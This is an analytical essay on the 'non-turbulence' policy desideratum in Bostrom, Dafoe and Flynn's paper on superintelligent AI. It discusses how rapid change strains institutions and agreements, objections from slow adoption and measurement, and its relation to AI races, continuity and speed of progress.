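# Avoiding turbulence in the transition to superintelligence: a policy desideratum of Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn

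## The paper, its method and its twelve desiderata

Non-turbulence is a policy goal for the period in which artificial intelligence comes to far exceed human intelligence. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018) lists twelve desiderata, or properties that a policy or governance arrangement ought to have, and non-turbulence is the fourth. The paper defines it to mean that a good path to superintelligence "avoids excessive efficiency losses from chaos and conflict" and that political systems stay stable and orderly, adapt successfully to change, and soften its disruptive effects on society.

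Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn never define turbulence itself, but they describe change so fast and large that it strains institutions, weakens existing agreements and makes long-range planning harder. Their definition of non-turbulence is less conservative than the name may suggest. It allows some loss, ruling out only "excessive" loss, and it requires political systems to adapt. A government that prevented all change would therefore fail the test, as would one that could not keep order.

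### The authors and the versions of the paper

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that ran from 2005 to 2024. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide public. Allan Dafoe was an assistant professor of political science at Yale when the first version of the paper came out, and Carrick Flynn was the institute's research project manager, according to the institute's 2016 annual review. Dafoe moved to Oxford in September 2018, according to the staff list in *AI*, a University of Oxford case study of research impact that cites the paper as one of six works of underlying research.

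All three signed the paper as members of the institute's Governance of AI Program. *Governing AI* (2018), an article by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that helped to fund the paper, traces the programme to a strategic AI research centre founded in 2015 and names Bostrom and Dafoe as its co-directors. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which Dafoe founded in 2018 as the programme's successor, dates the programme to 2017. GovAI left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent non-profit.

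The paper has had three titles. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn released it as a working paper in December 2016 under the title *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*. It then became *Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, the name GovAI used in its annual report for 2018, and finally *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach*. Version 4.3 (2018) has this last title, as does the chapter that Oxford University Press published in 2020 in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a volume of seventeen essays edited by S. Matthew Liao. Symons (2025) reports in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that much of that volume grew out of a 2016 conference at New York University.

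The paper changed in more than its title between 2016 and 2018. Bostrom and colleagues first opened their abstract by stating that machine superintelligence could plausibly arrive in the coming decades or century, but by 2018 they opened it with a "speculative prospect" whose implications they would consider. A forum member who compared the two versions in *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* found that the 2016 version mentioned the vector field method only briefly, and that its desideratum "Responsibility and wisdom" had since grown into three. The comparison did not go section by section, but its list of main changes includes nothing about non-turbulence or the neighbouring desiderata.

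### The scenario the authors assume

Bostrom and colleagues use "superintelligence" to mean general AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities and can bring revolutionary technological and economic advances in a very wide range of sectors, much faster than people are used to. They picture cheap machines that could replace almost all human labour, including scientific research and invention, except where customers want human work for its own sake, as with handmade goods. Early superintelligent systems may quickly build better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion". This would speed up progress in other technologies and raise economic growth rates, plausibly by a factor in the hundreds or thousands.

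A calculation elsewhere in the paper helps illustrate how fast the transition could be. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn calculate that for 5% of the world economy to provide every person alive with $40,000 a year, the economy would have to grow to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. Over the past century, world output per person has doubled roughly every 35 years, and at that rate six doublings take some 210 years. The economist Robin Hanson, whom they cite, expects a doubling every year or even every month once human-level machine intelligence exists in the form of emulated human brains. Six doublings would then take between six months and six years. Even six years is short for institutions that commonly need years or decades to negotiate and adopt a new international norm.

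Bostrom and colleagues assume this scenario without arguing that it is likely. They say they do not claim to offer sufficient evidence of its plausibility, and they invite readers who reject it to treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise. In a footnote they mention surveys in which most machine learning researchers thought human-level machine intelligence more likely than not by 2050 or 2060, but the argument does not rest on those figures.

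Symons, a philosopher reviewing Liao's volume, complains that some of Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's considerations arguably depend on unrealistically optimistic predictions of an imminent singularity, the point at which machine intelligence escapes human control or comprehension. This seems a little unfair, because they suppose that superintelligence arrives this century, which need not mean soon, and their conclusions are conditional on its arriving at all. Symons more usefully suggests reading the scenario as a "philosophical fable", much as early modern philosophers used the state of nature, which can clarify what governments are for even if nobody ever lived in it. On this reading, the scenario can be fictional and still raise real problems. Symons includes among these the pace of social and cultural change, which governments face with or without superintelligence.

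If governments face rapid change anyway, they need a reason to give stability more weight in this scenario than in any other. The reason Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn give depends on their method.

### The vector field method

Bostrom and colleagues start from the many views that people already hold and ask in which direction a change of circumstances should move each view. Policy arguments more commonly defend one moral or political standard against its rivals, or assume a standard, work out what follows from it, and perhaps repeat this with another. Bostrom and colleagues call their method a vector field, which in mathematics attaches an arrow to every point of a space. Here the points are political positions and the arrows are recommended shifts. They use the term as a metaphor, without quantifying anything.

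They do give a schematic form. However much emphasis *X* a view gives to some goal at present, there are special circumstances *Y* under which it should give the goal emphasis *f*(*X*) instead. A special circumstance is a feature of the transition to superintelligence that ordinary policy lacks or has to a lesser degree. This answers part of the question that Symons's reading raises, since a circumstance need not be unique to superintelligence, only more extreme there.

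Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goal is political stability and that *f* adds 2 to its weight. Stability then rises from a weight of 3 today to 5 on one view, and from 6 to 8 on another. The two views still differ by 3, but stability now matters more on both, and a policymaker can use that without first deciding which view is right.

Adding a constant is the simplest case, but *f* could also multiply every weight. Multiplying by 1.5 would move the same two views to 4.5 and 9, so both weights would still rise, but the gap between them would grow. The choice between the two functions matters most for someone who gives stability no weight, because addition would raise that weight to 2 and multiplication would leave it at 0. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn do not specify the shape of *f* for non-turbulence, so the method gives only the direction of the change. They also allow for cases in which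 *f* changes what the goal means. In their example, some kinds of economic inequality might cease to matter under superintelligence and others might come to matter more.

The method fails if no rule connects how different views should change, for example if the view with weight 3 should move to 5, the view with weight 6 should drop to 4, and a third should stay where it is. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn call *f* in such a case "nothing more than a lookup table". Analysts then have to find each ideology's answer separately and go back to the two ordinary ways of proceeding. Every desideratum on the list therefore depends on a claim that could be false, that the special circumstances push many different views the same way.

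The claim looks fairly safe for non-turbulence. Egalitarians, libertarians and nationalists all need working institutions and reliable agreements to get what they want. The difficult cases are people who want the present order to fall, or who expect to gain from disorder. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn aim to be "somewhat neutral" among common views and interests held by influential actors, rather than to persuade everybody, and such actors presumably have more to lose from upheaval than most people.

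Besides having a shared direction, a desideratum must meet a universalizability condition, which Bostrom and colleagues add in a footnote. The condition excludes any recommendation that nobody would want everyone to follow. Suppose the transition gave each of two countries a stronger reason than usual to harm the other. One could turn this into general advice to put more emphasis on attacking each other, but nobody would want that as a general policy, so it is excluded. Non-turbulence meets the condition easily, because each country is better off if its rivals avoid chaos too.

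### The twelve desiderata

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn arrange their desiderata under four headings. Efficiency covers whatever protects or enlarges the total available to everyone. They follow economists in calling an outcome inefficient if another possible outcome would be better for some people and worse for nobody. Allocation concerns who gets what. Population concerns the creation of new beings, especially digital minds whose welfare might matter morally. The fourth heading, process, concerns how a society reaches its decisions rather than the outcomes themselves.

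| Heading | Desideratum | In plain words | Special circumstance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Reach safe superintelligence with high probability, and spread its benefits soon | AI could expand what the economy can produce much further and faster than usual |
| Efficiency | AI safety | Have techniques that make superintelligent AI behave as intended, and conditions that encourage their use | The risk of destruction, up to human extinction, may not be very small |
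| Efficiency | Conditional stabilization | Take drastic stabilizing measures in time, if catastrophe would follow without them | Global coordination could fail catastrophically |
| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Avoid excessive losses from chaos and conflict; keep political systems stable and able to adapt | Change is unusually fast and large |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | Give a share of the gains to everyone who bears the risk | The transition endangers people who never took part or consented |
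| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | Satisfy the many values that would cost only a minute fraction of total resources | Vast new wealth makes generosity cheap |
| Allocation | Continuity | Keep order, and avoid needless concentration or reshuffling of wealth and power | Positions may shift drastically, and nobody yet knows who will gain |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | Avoid or minimize the mistreatment of sentient digital minds | Such minds would be unfamiliar, hard to see and cheap to create in great numbers |
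| Population | Population policy | Coordinate decisions to create new beings, with foresight | Digital populations could grow fast enough to depress incomes to subsistence or swamp an electorate |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom, technical understanding | Put the transition in the hands of some agency with uncommon levels of all three | The questions are new, deep and technical |
| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Be able to decide fast and act globally, or else to slow development down | Momentous events may follow one another very quickly |
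| Process | Adaptability | Let rules, norms and laws change to fit new conditions | AI could undermine principles such as consent and political participation |

The "epsilon" in epsilon-magnanimity is the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity. Conditional stabilization sounds like non-turbulence but is different. It applies only if a failure of global coordination would otherwise end in catastrophe, and the measures that Bostrom and colleagues have in mind are severe: intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous knowledge, or a singleton, which is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. AI races, in which developers neglect safety in order to be first, also belong with these coordination failures, and Bostrom and colleagues do not discuss them under turbulence.

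Continuity is the other desideratum closely related to avoiding turbulence. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn connect it with two possible effects of turbulence on who holds wealth and influence. Concentration means that income or influence becomes more unequally distributed; in the limit, one person, organization or nation owns and controls everything. Permutation means that future wealth and influence become less correlated with present wealth and influence. If the richest and the poorest family in a town exchanged fortunes, that would be permutation without concentration, since the town would be as unequal as before. Turbulence thus appears twice among the desiderata, as waste under efficiency and as a cause of these shifts under allocation.

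The paper's table lists "Reducing turbulence" as the special circumstance for non-turbulence, but that is a remedy. Judging by the paper's text, the circumstance is the speed and magnitude of change, which is probably the least specific to AI of the four under efficiency. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a forum post, says that the technical details of AI matter most under efficiency and population, and that the allocation and process desiderata would suit any technological revolution. Yet the post had already identified turbulence as a natural concern by imagining life on the eve of the industrial revolution. This suggests that non-turbulence belongs in the more general group, and that historical cases of rapid change may bear on it more directly than on AI safety.

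Bostrom and colleagues offer the desiderata as criteria for judging proposals from governments, companies and research funders. They propose no concrete policy themselves. They leave that to further research, and say that each proposal would have to suit the capacities, resources and political constraints of whoever carried it out. They do not claim that the list is complete or rank the twelve desiderata, although some, such as speedy progress and the avoidance of turbulence, can conflict.

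## How rapid change is said to cause losses

Bostrom and colleagues make their whole case for avoiding turbulence in one paragraph. They argue that large, rapid change could strain institutions, agreements and planning, which would make it harder for states, and for groups within a state, to gain from coordination.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn leave the links between these steps mostly implicit, but they are easy to fill in. Negotiators write an agreement for the circumstances they know, and a treaty that caps bombers restrains nobody once missiles can do the same job. Rapid change also makes planning harder, because a government building a power station has to guess what people will need decades later. Coordination depends on both agreements and planning, since it usually requires each party to give something up now in return for something that others will do later. A party that doubts whether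 the others will keep to the bargain, or whether the bargain will still matter, has less reason to give anything up.

Bostrom and colleagues think a national government may rush through badly designed regulations, or its well-designed ones may fail to keep pace with technology and society. Avoiding one mistake makes the other more likely, because careful drafting takes time. They think the risks between countries are "possibly even greater", because international institutions are weaker, states share less of a common culture, and new norms can take decades to develop.

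The resulting loss can be a temporary fall in welfare, such as a few years of unemployment, or a higher risk of a worse long-term outcome, such as a badly designed international regime that nobody can later undo. The long-term risk matters far more to anyone who cares about the distant future. Bostrom and colleagues add elsewhere that excessive turbulence could reduce the influence of human values on the future. They do not explain how, but presumably people who cannot plan have less say in what happens.

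Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn conclude that, "other things equal", it is desirable that turbulence be "minimized or well-managed". This wording leaves open that some turbulence may be worth bearing for the sake of something else, such as earlier medical advances, and that change can be fast if institutions can cope with it. A policymaker can therefore pursue non-turbulence by slowing the change or by strengthening the institutions. In the paragraph where they argue this, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn favour neither approach. They describe a mechanism that could cause losses, but they cite no evidence and do not estimate how large the losses might be.

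### An agreement that may not last

Doubt about the future can prevent a worthwhile agreement. Suppose two states are considering a treaty. Each must give up 5 to negotiate it, and will gain 10 if it lasts and nothing if it collapses. If *p* is the chance that the treaty lasts, each state's expected net gain is 10*p* − 5, which is negative when *p* is below 0.5.

In calm conditions *p* is 0.9, so each state expects a net gain of 4 and both sign. If rapid change lowers *p* to 0.4, each state expects a net loss of 1 and neither signs. Together they lose an expected gain of 8, although the treaty would be worth as much as before if it lasted. A count of broken treaties would not include this loss, because the states never signed one.

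The states stop signing once *p* falls below 0.5, but they can recover some of the gain by managing turbulence better, without reducing it. If they cut the cost of negotiating from 5 to 3, for example, each expects a net gain of 1 even when *p* is 0.4.

Rapid change may also raise the stakes. Bostrom and colleagues expect coordination to matter more in the transition to superintelligence, because new technologies could make failures catastrophic. Suppose the treaty is now worth 20 to each state if it lasts. With *p* at 0.4, each expects a net gain of 3, so both sign. With *p* at 0.9, each would expect a net gain of 13. Higher stakes may therefore lead states to sign an unreliable treaty, but they also increase the loss from turbulence. Unreliability now reduces each state's expected gain by 10, compared with 4 when the stakes were lower.

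### A century of change in a decade

The example assumes that *p* falls, which is to be expected if institutions move more slowly than technology, as they do. The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI able to replace human researchers would probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Global research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once the AI total rivals the human one, total research effort should grow much faster.

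To illustrate such a pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into the decade after 1925. The first atomic bomb test then comes in early 1927, about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. People walk on the moon in mid-1929. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote of the real crisis that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a quite different and much riskier course.

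The same arithmetic applies to treaties. A treaty might take eight years from first proposal to entry into force, which is quick by the standards that Bostrom and colleagues describe. If each decade brought a century's worth of change, eighty years' worth would happen before the treaty took effect. Diplomats who began work in 1925 on regulating military aircraft would finish in 1933 with the technology of 2005, including nuclear missiles, spy satellites and the internet, and few of their original clauses would still be relevant.

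MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that rapid change causes trouble when some processes do not speed up with the rest, such as human thought and learning, and the fixed schedules of many institutions. If every historical process accelerated equally, the same events would happen sooner. They illustrate the problem with an imagined century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They also give a real example from the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. At ten times the pace of change, a month's delay would matter as much as a ten-month delay does now.

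AI might speed up institutions too. If it cut the eight-year treaty process to about ten months, the world would change about as much during that process as it does now. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that superintelligent advisers could help significantly, but still expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit good decision-making. This seems right for treaties at least, because governments would still have to agree to a text that a machine can draft in minutes.

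MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that faster progress would bring distinctive challenges, for which people should prepare now. They say explicitly that they are not claiming it would be worse than progress at the usual rate. Their argument therefore supports the middle step in the case for non-turbulence, that institutions fall behind, but leaves open whether a fast transition would be a loss on balance.

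### Evidence that institutions lag behind AI

Institutions already struggle with change far slower than a century's worth per decade. The capabilities of the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts. They give the example of using training compute, the amount of computation that goes into building a model, to decide which models need stricter risk management. Developers have since learned to improve a model by giving it more computation when it answers questions, which a threshold on training compute does not capture.

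Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evidence dilemma" that closely matches the two domestic failures in Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's paragraph. Governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious than Bostrom and colleagues about international coordination, pointing out that it constrains national sovereignty, can involve long negotiations and leaves countries less room to experiment with regulation. It is thus not always a loss when an agreement weakens, because some agreements bind countries to rules that no longer suit them.

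Economists have begun to discuss the same problem. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model what happens when AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. They find it plausible that faster transitions cause greater losses. Their main example is labour markets, and they note that some economists argue this happened in the "China shock", when Chinese imports rapidly displaced American manufacturing jobs. They also expect that regulators, democratic procedures, legal frameworks and infrastructure might lag behind rapidly accelerating AI. However, these are brief remarks at the end of a technical paper, and the point about institutions is supported by citations to Bostrom's own *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, so they are better evidence that the idea has spread to economics than independent confirmation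 of it.

The European Union's AI Act is an example. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and the Council and the European Parliament then made several changes, including a new chapter on general-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series. The final text appeared in July 2024, and the Act will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). In 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone some of its central duties before they had begun to apply. These duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports a delay of 16 months for standalone systems, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Companies will therefore first have to meet these duties about six years after the Commission's proposal, a period that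 would bring sixty years' worth of change at MacAskill and Moorhouse's pace.

It is less clear that the speed of AI caused the delay. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), recalls that discussion of the amendment focused on simplification, lighter burdens and European competitiveness. She thinks the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and concludes that Brussels only gave itself more time. Philip Haynes, a professor of public policy who wrote ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* in November 2026, likewise connects the revision with political debate over innovation, competitiveness and public protection.

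The same amendment can also be seen as successful adaptation. Haynes notes that it extended restrictions on harmful uses of AI, including nonconsensual intimate deepfakes, and Mills reports that the Act's transparency duties took effect on schedule in August 2026. But the European Parliament adopted the amendment only in June, less than two months before the high-risk duties were due. A company that had spent two years preparing for August could reasonably complain that long-range planning had become harder.

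### The objection that adoption is slow

The argument for non-turbulence depends on rapid progress in AI soon causing rapid change in society. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny this in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of products, adoption, and wider diffusion. They argue that diffusion takes decades because people and organizations have to change how they work. If they are right, institutions have time to adapt and the argument fails.

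One of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples is electricity, which hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factories gained little from it until their owners redesigned the whole layout. Safety concerns slow adoption further. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but this use took up at most 3.5% of working hours.

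More recent evidence on diffusion is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report a survey of over 5,000 executives, published in 2026. Nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *When will average people feel AI’s impact?* (2026), calls AI "still a rounding error in everyday life". But Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users and say that people have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer. The change is faster still inside AI companies. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

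Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, as incoherent. One can reject the scenario for that reason and still accept Bostrom and colleagues' conditional claim. But Narayanan and Kapoor also say that their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. They therefore dispute that fast AI progress would lead to fast social change, which the conditional claim assumes.

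Slow adoption may not protect society in the scenario that Bostrom and colleagues assume, for two reasons. First, machines in that scenario could do almost all human work, presumably including much of the redesign of factories and offices that slowed the adoption of electricity. Second, some effects of AI need very few adopters. A hospital has to retrain its staff before a diagnostic tool is of much use, so slow institutions delay the benefits. But a single group with a new weapon or method of cyberattack can harm millions of people who have adopted nothing, and slow institutions delay the defence against it.

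Narayanan and Kapoor also say that regulation is part of the reason AI spreads slowly where mistakes could do serious harm, and they cite the EU's AI Act as an example. The EU has since postponed the duties they had in mind. If regulators are partly responsible for slow diffusion, then society's time to adapt depends on regulators continuing to do their job, and turbulence threatens their ability to do it.

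Evidence from 2026 points to an acceleration in AI capability, as distinct from diffusion. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the AI evaluation organization METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four other measures of capability.

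How long this will last is uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the jump was a single event rather than a new trend, but regulators would still have much the same problem of dealing with two years of progress in a few months. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on an index of capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain from AI when models had advanced about 16 points, or 9% per point. This average over the period is below the threshold, but Cunningham and colleagues believe the figure is rising.

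AI capabilities therefore seem to be advancing faster than most firms and governments can use them or respond to them. Narayanan and Kapoor have come closer to the concern behind non-turbulence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they still hold that human and organizational change limits the pace of transformation, but they now describe a "turbulent period" in which institutions are an important source of stability and need serious reform. They add that slowing change can provide valuable time, but that preserving the status quo for its own sake obstructs progress. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn could agree with nearly all of this, since their definition also requires political systems to adapt.

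### The objection that turbulence has no measure

Bostrom and colleagues do not say how large losses must be to count as "excessive" or how to measure turbulence. A critic could object that the desideratum therefore rules out nothing, because supporters of any path can call its losses acceptable.

The vector field method partly answers this objection. Recommending that policymakers give stability more weight than usual requires only a direction of change, and preferring one policy to another requires only a judgement about which would cause more disruption. But the critic is right that saying a particular path fails the test requires a threshold.

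Measures of AI capability are the most obvious candidates for an indicator, but they have known defects. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss useful for research but notes that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure despite almost three years of progress in later training, so anyone tracking only loss would have thought that little had changed.

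Other measures may instead overstate the change people experience. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam checks benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete against data on real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The problem may be getting worse, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

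A better indicator of turbulence than even a perfect measure of capability would compare the time an institution needs to respond with the time it takes for circumstances to make the response obsolete, because the same pace of change can overwhelm one institution and leave another unaffected. In the treaty example, the response time stays at eight years while the time to obsolescence shrinks to a tenth of what it was. For actual laws, researchers could record how long each takes from proposal to application, and how soon afterwards technology overtakes it, as happened with the thresholds on training compute.

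Welfare losses need their own indicators, such as how long displaced workers take to find comparable jobs. For agreements, one could count how many last their intended term, though this would miss treaties that are never signed. The typical length of new contracts and treaties might reveal some of those, since parties who expect upheaval will probably commit for shorter periods.

All such figures need interpretation. A government that amends its AI rules every year, for example, may be adapting well or may have drafted them badly. To find out which, one would have to check whether the amended rules reduced the harm they were meant to reduce and whether the people subject to them had time to comply.

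## How non-turbulence fits and conflicts with the other desiderata

Bostrom and colleagues address AI races under conditional stabilization rather than non-turbulence. They expect a race to reduce investment in safety research and make developers less willing to delay a launch for testing. Losses from a race are easy to confuse with losses from turbulence because the definition of non-turbulence mentions conflict.

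### AI races

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) gives the simplest account of how a race does this. In its model, each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or full safety when *μ* is at least *en*. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. In the two-team case, halving the enmity removes the risk, but if enmity stays at 1 and each team learns its own capability, the risk rises to 67%.

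The danger in this model comes from neglected safety, not the pace of change. Teams could race in a society that has decades to adapt, and a company without rivals could release AI faster than institutions can cope with. But in practice, races probably increase speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs get through this period in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff. By speeding up, each lab improves its chance of a commercial prize but bears only part of the added risk.

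Gan takes the 18 months from a published scenario and fits the model to it, so the 69 months is the more informative result. Even 69 months is shorter than the eight years of the treaty in the earlier example. The racing labs also make half of their progress in the last three months, when regulators would have the least time to respond. The joint payoff includes only the labs, so the common rule does not account for strained institutions.

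A race between the United States and China could cause a more dangerous kind of turbulence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect it to speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis. Each side would also struggle to judge the balance of power, because AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and both might go to war believing they had a good chance of winning. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing yet, and acknowledge that AI could also help states monitor arms control agreements.

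Turbulence can in turn intensify a race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that states that could build superintelligence face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would race whatever the other did. If this is right, restraint depends on confidence in agreements, and turbulence weakens that confidence.

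Whether rivals hold back also depends on what they can observe about each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which cites Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's paper for its analysis of AI competition, models two firms that can each speed up or pause at any time. At intermediate levels of risk, each firm holds back because the other would start racing if it cheated. If a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, it can build a lead before its rival reacts, and a long enough delay makes restraint impossible to sustain. Faster progress should make the same delay more dangerous, since the hidden lead would be larger. Armstrong and colleagues find that information increases the risk, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other afterwards, whereas real developers can.

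### Waste, concentration and permutation

Continuity is harder to separate from non-turbulence than conditional stabilization is, because continuity, like non-turbulence, requires order. Suppose three actors hold 50, 30 and 20 units of wealth. The table shows three ways a transition could affect them.

| Outcome | A | B | C | Total | Correlation with present wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 | 1.00 |
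| Efficiency loss | 45 | 27 | 18 | 90 | 1.00 |
| Concentration | 80 | 15 | 5 | 100 | 0.98 |
| Permutation | 20 | 50 | 30 | 100 | −0.50 |

The efficiency loss makes everyone 10% poorer but leaves their shares unchanged, so it conflicts only with non-turbulence. Concentration and permutation waste nothing and conflict only with continuity. Concentration preserves the ranking of the actors but widens the gaps between them, while permutation redistributes the same three fortunes among them. A real upheaval could combine all three changes and leave the actors with, say, 8, 72 and 10.

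If the economy became 50 times larger while C's share fell from 20% to 5%, C would own 250 units, more than twelve times its present wealth. C might welcome that as a consumer, but influence over other people does not grow with the economy, and C's share of that influence might fall by three quarters.

Bostrom and colleagues describe four ways in which superintelligence could shift wealth and power, without claiming that any of them is likely:

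- AI replaces human labour, so more income goes to owners of capital, which people hold less equally than they earn wages.
- Whoever builds superintelligence first gains a decisive advantage over everyone else.
- Unpredictable technological change rewards lucky bets and ruins established skills and businesses.
- Automated surveillance and policing let a regime rule without support from the public or wider elites.

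Gains from lucky bets depend on upheaval, whereas owners of capital, a leading developer or a surveillance state could all gain even in a perfectly orderly transition. A policy could therefore satisfy non-turbulence and still fail badly on continuity. People also cannot fully protect themselves against upheaval by spreading their investments, because many young companies are closed to outside investors and a country that depends on one industry cannot quickly take up another. By the time investors recognize a new kind of asset, they may have missed much of its growth.

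Non-turbulence and sharing the gains widely support each other when sharing serves as insurance. Nobody yet knows who will gain most from superintelligence, so the parties might all prefer a promise to share the gains over a gamble on being the winner. Bostrom and colleagues think the same is true of power, because most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives. But a promise to share is worth little unless the institutions that would enforce it survive the transition.

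### Speed and stability

A strong proposal would satisfy every desideratum to a high degree, but Bostrom and colleagues give no ranking or weights for cases where that is impossible, and none can be derived from their method. Suppose a government gives rapid progress a weight of 6 and stability a weight of 4. If the prospect of superintelligence adds 2 to each, progress still takes priority when they conflict. If it adds 2 to progress and 5 to stability, stability takes priority, by 9 to 8. A government that knows only that both weights should rise cannot tell which goal should take priority.

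Non-turbulence conflicts most directly with expeditious progress, because faster progress brings benefits sooner but puts more strain on institutions. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that medicine could free people from ageing not long after superintelligence arrives. A ten-year delay could therefore deprive an elderly person of the chance of a far longer life.

Someone who cares mainly about the distant future would judge the same delay differently. Suppose hurrying adds one percentage point to the risk of a permanently worthless future, and every year of a good future is equally valuable. If a good future would last *T* years, hurrying loses 0.01*T* years of value on average, while the delay loses 10. Hurrying is therefore worse whenever *T* exceeds 1,000.

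In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the question from the standpoint of people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and argues that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. On many assumptions, he finds it best to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. The pause would give institutions some time to prepare, but probably not enough to negotiate a treaty. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Haggstrom is 58 and fears dying in an AI catastrophe before 65, so even the interests of living people do not clearly favour speed.

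Slowing down can also postpone turbulence instead of preventing it. In Gan's model, computing capacity doubles every six months whatever the labs do, so labs that halve the share of it they devote to research, from 50% to 25%, finish after 22 months instead of 18. If companies keep building data centres during a pause, it could end in a sharper burst of change than the one it interrupted.

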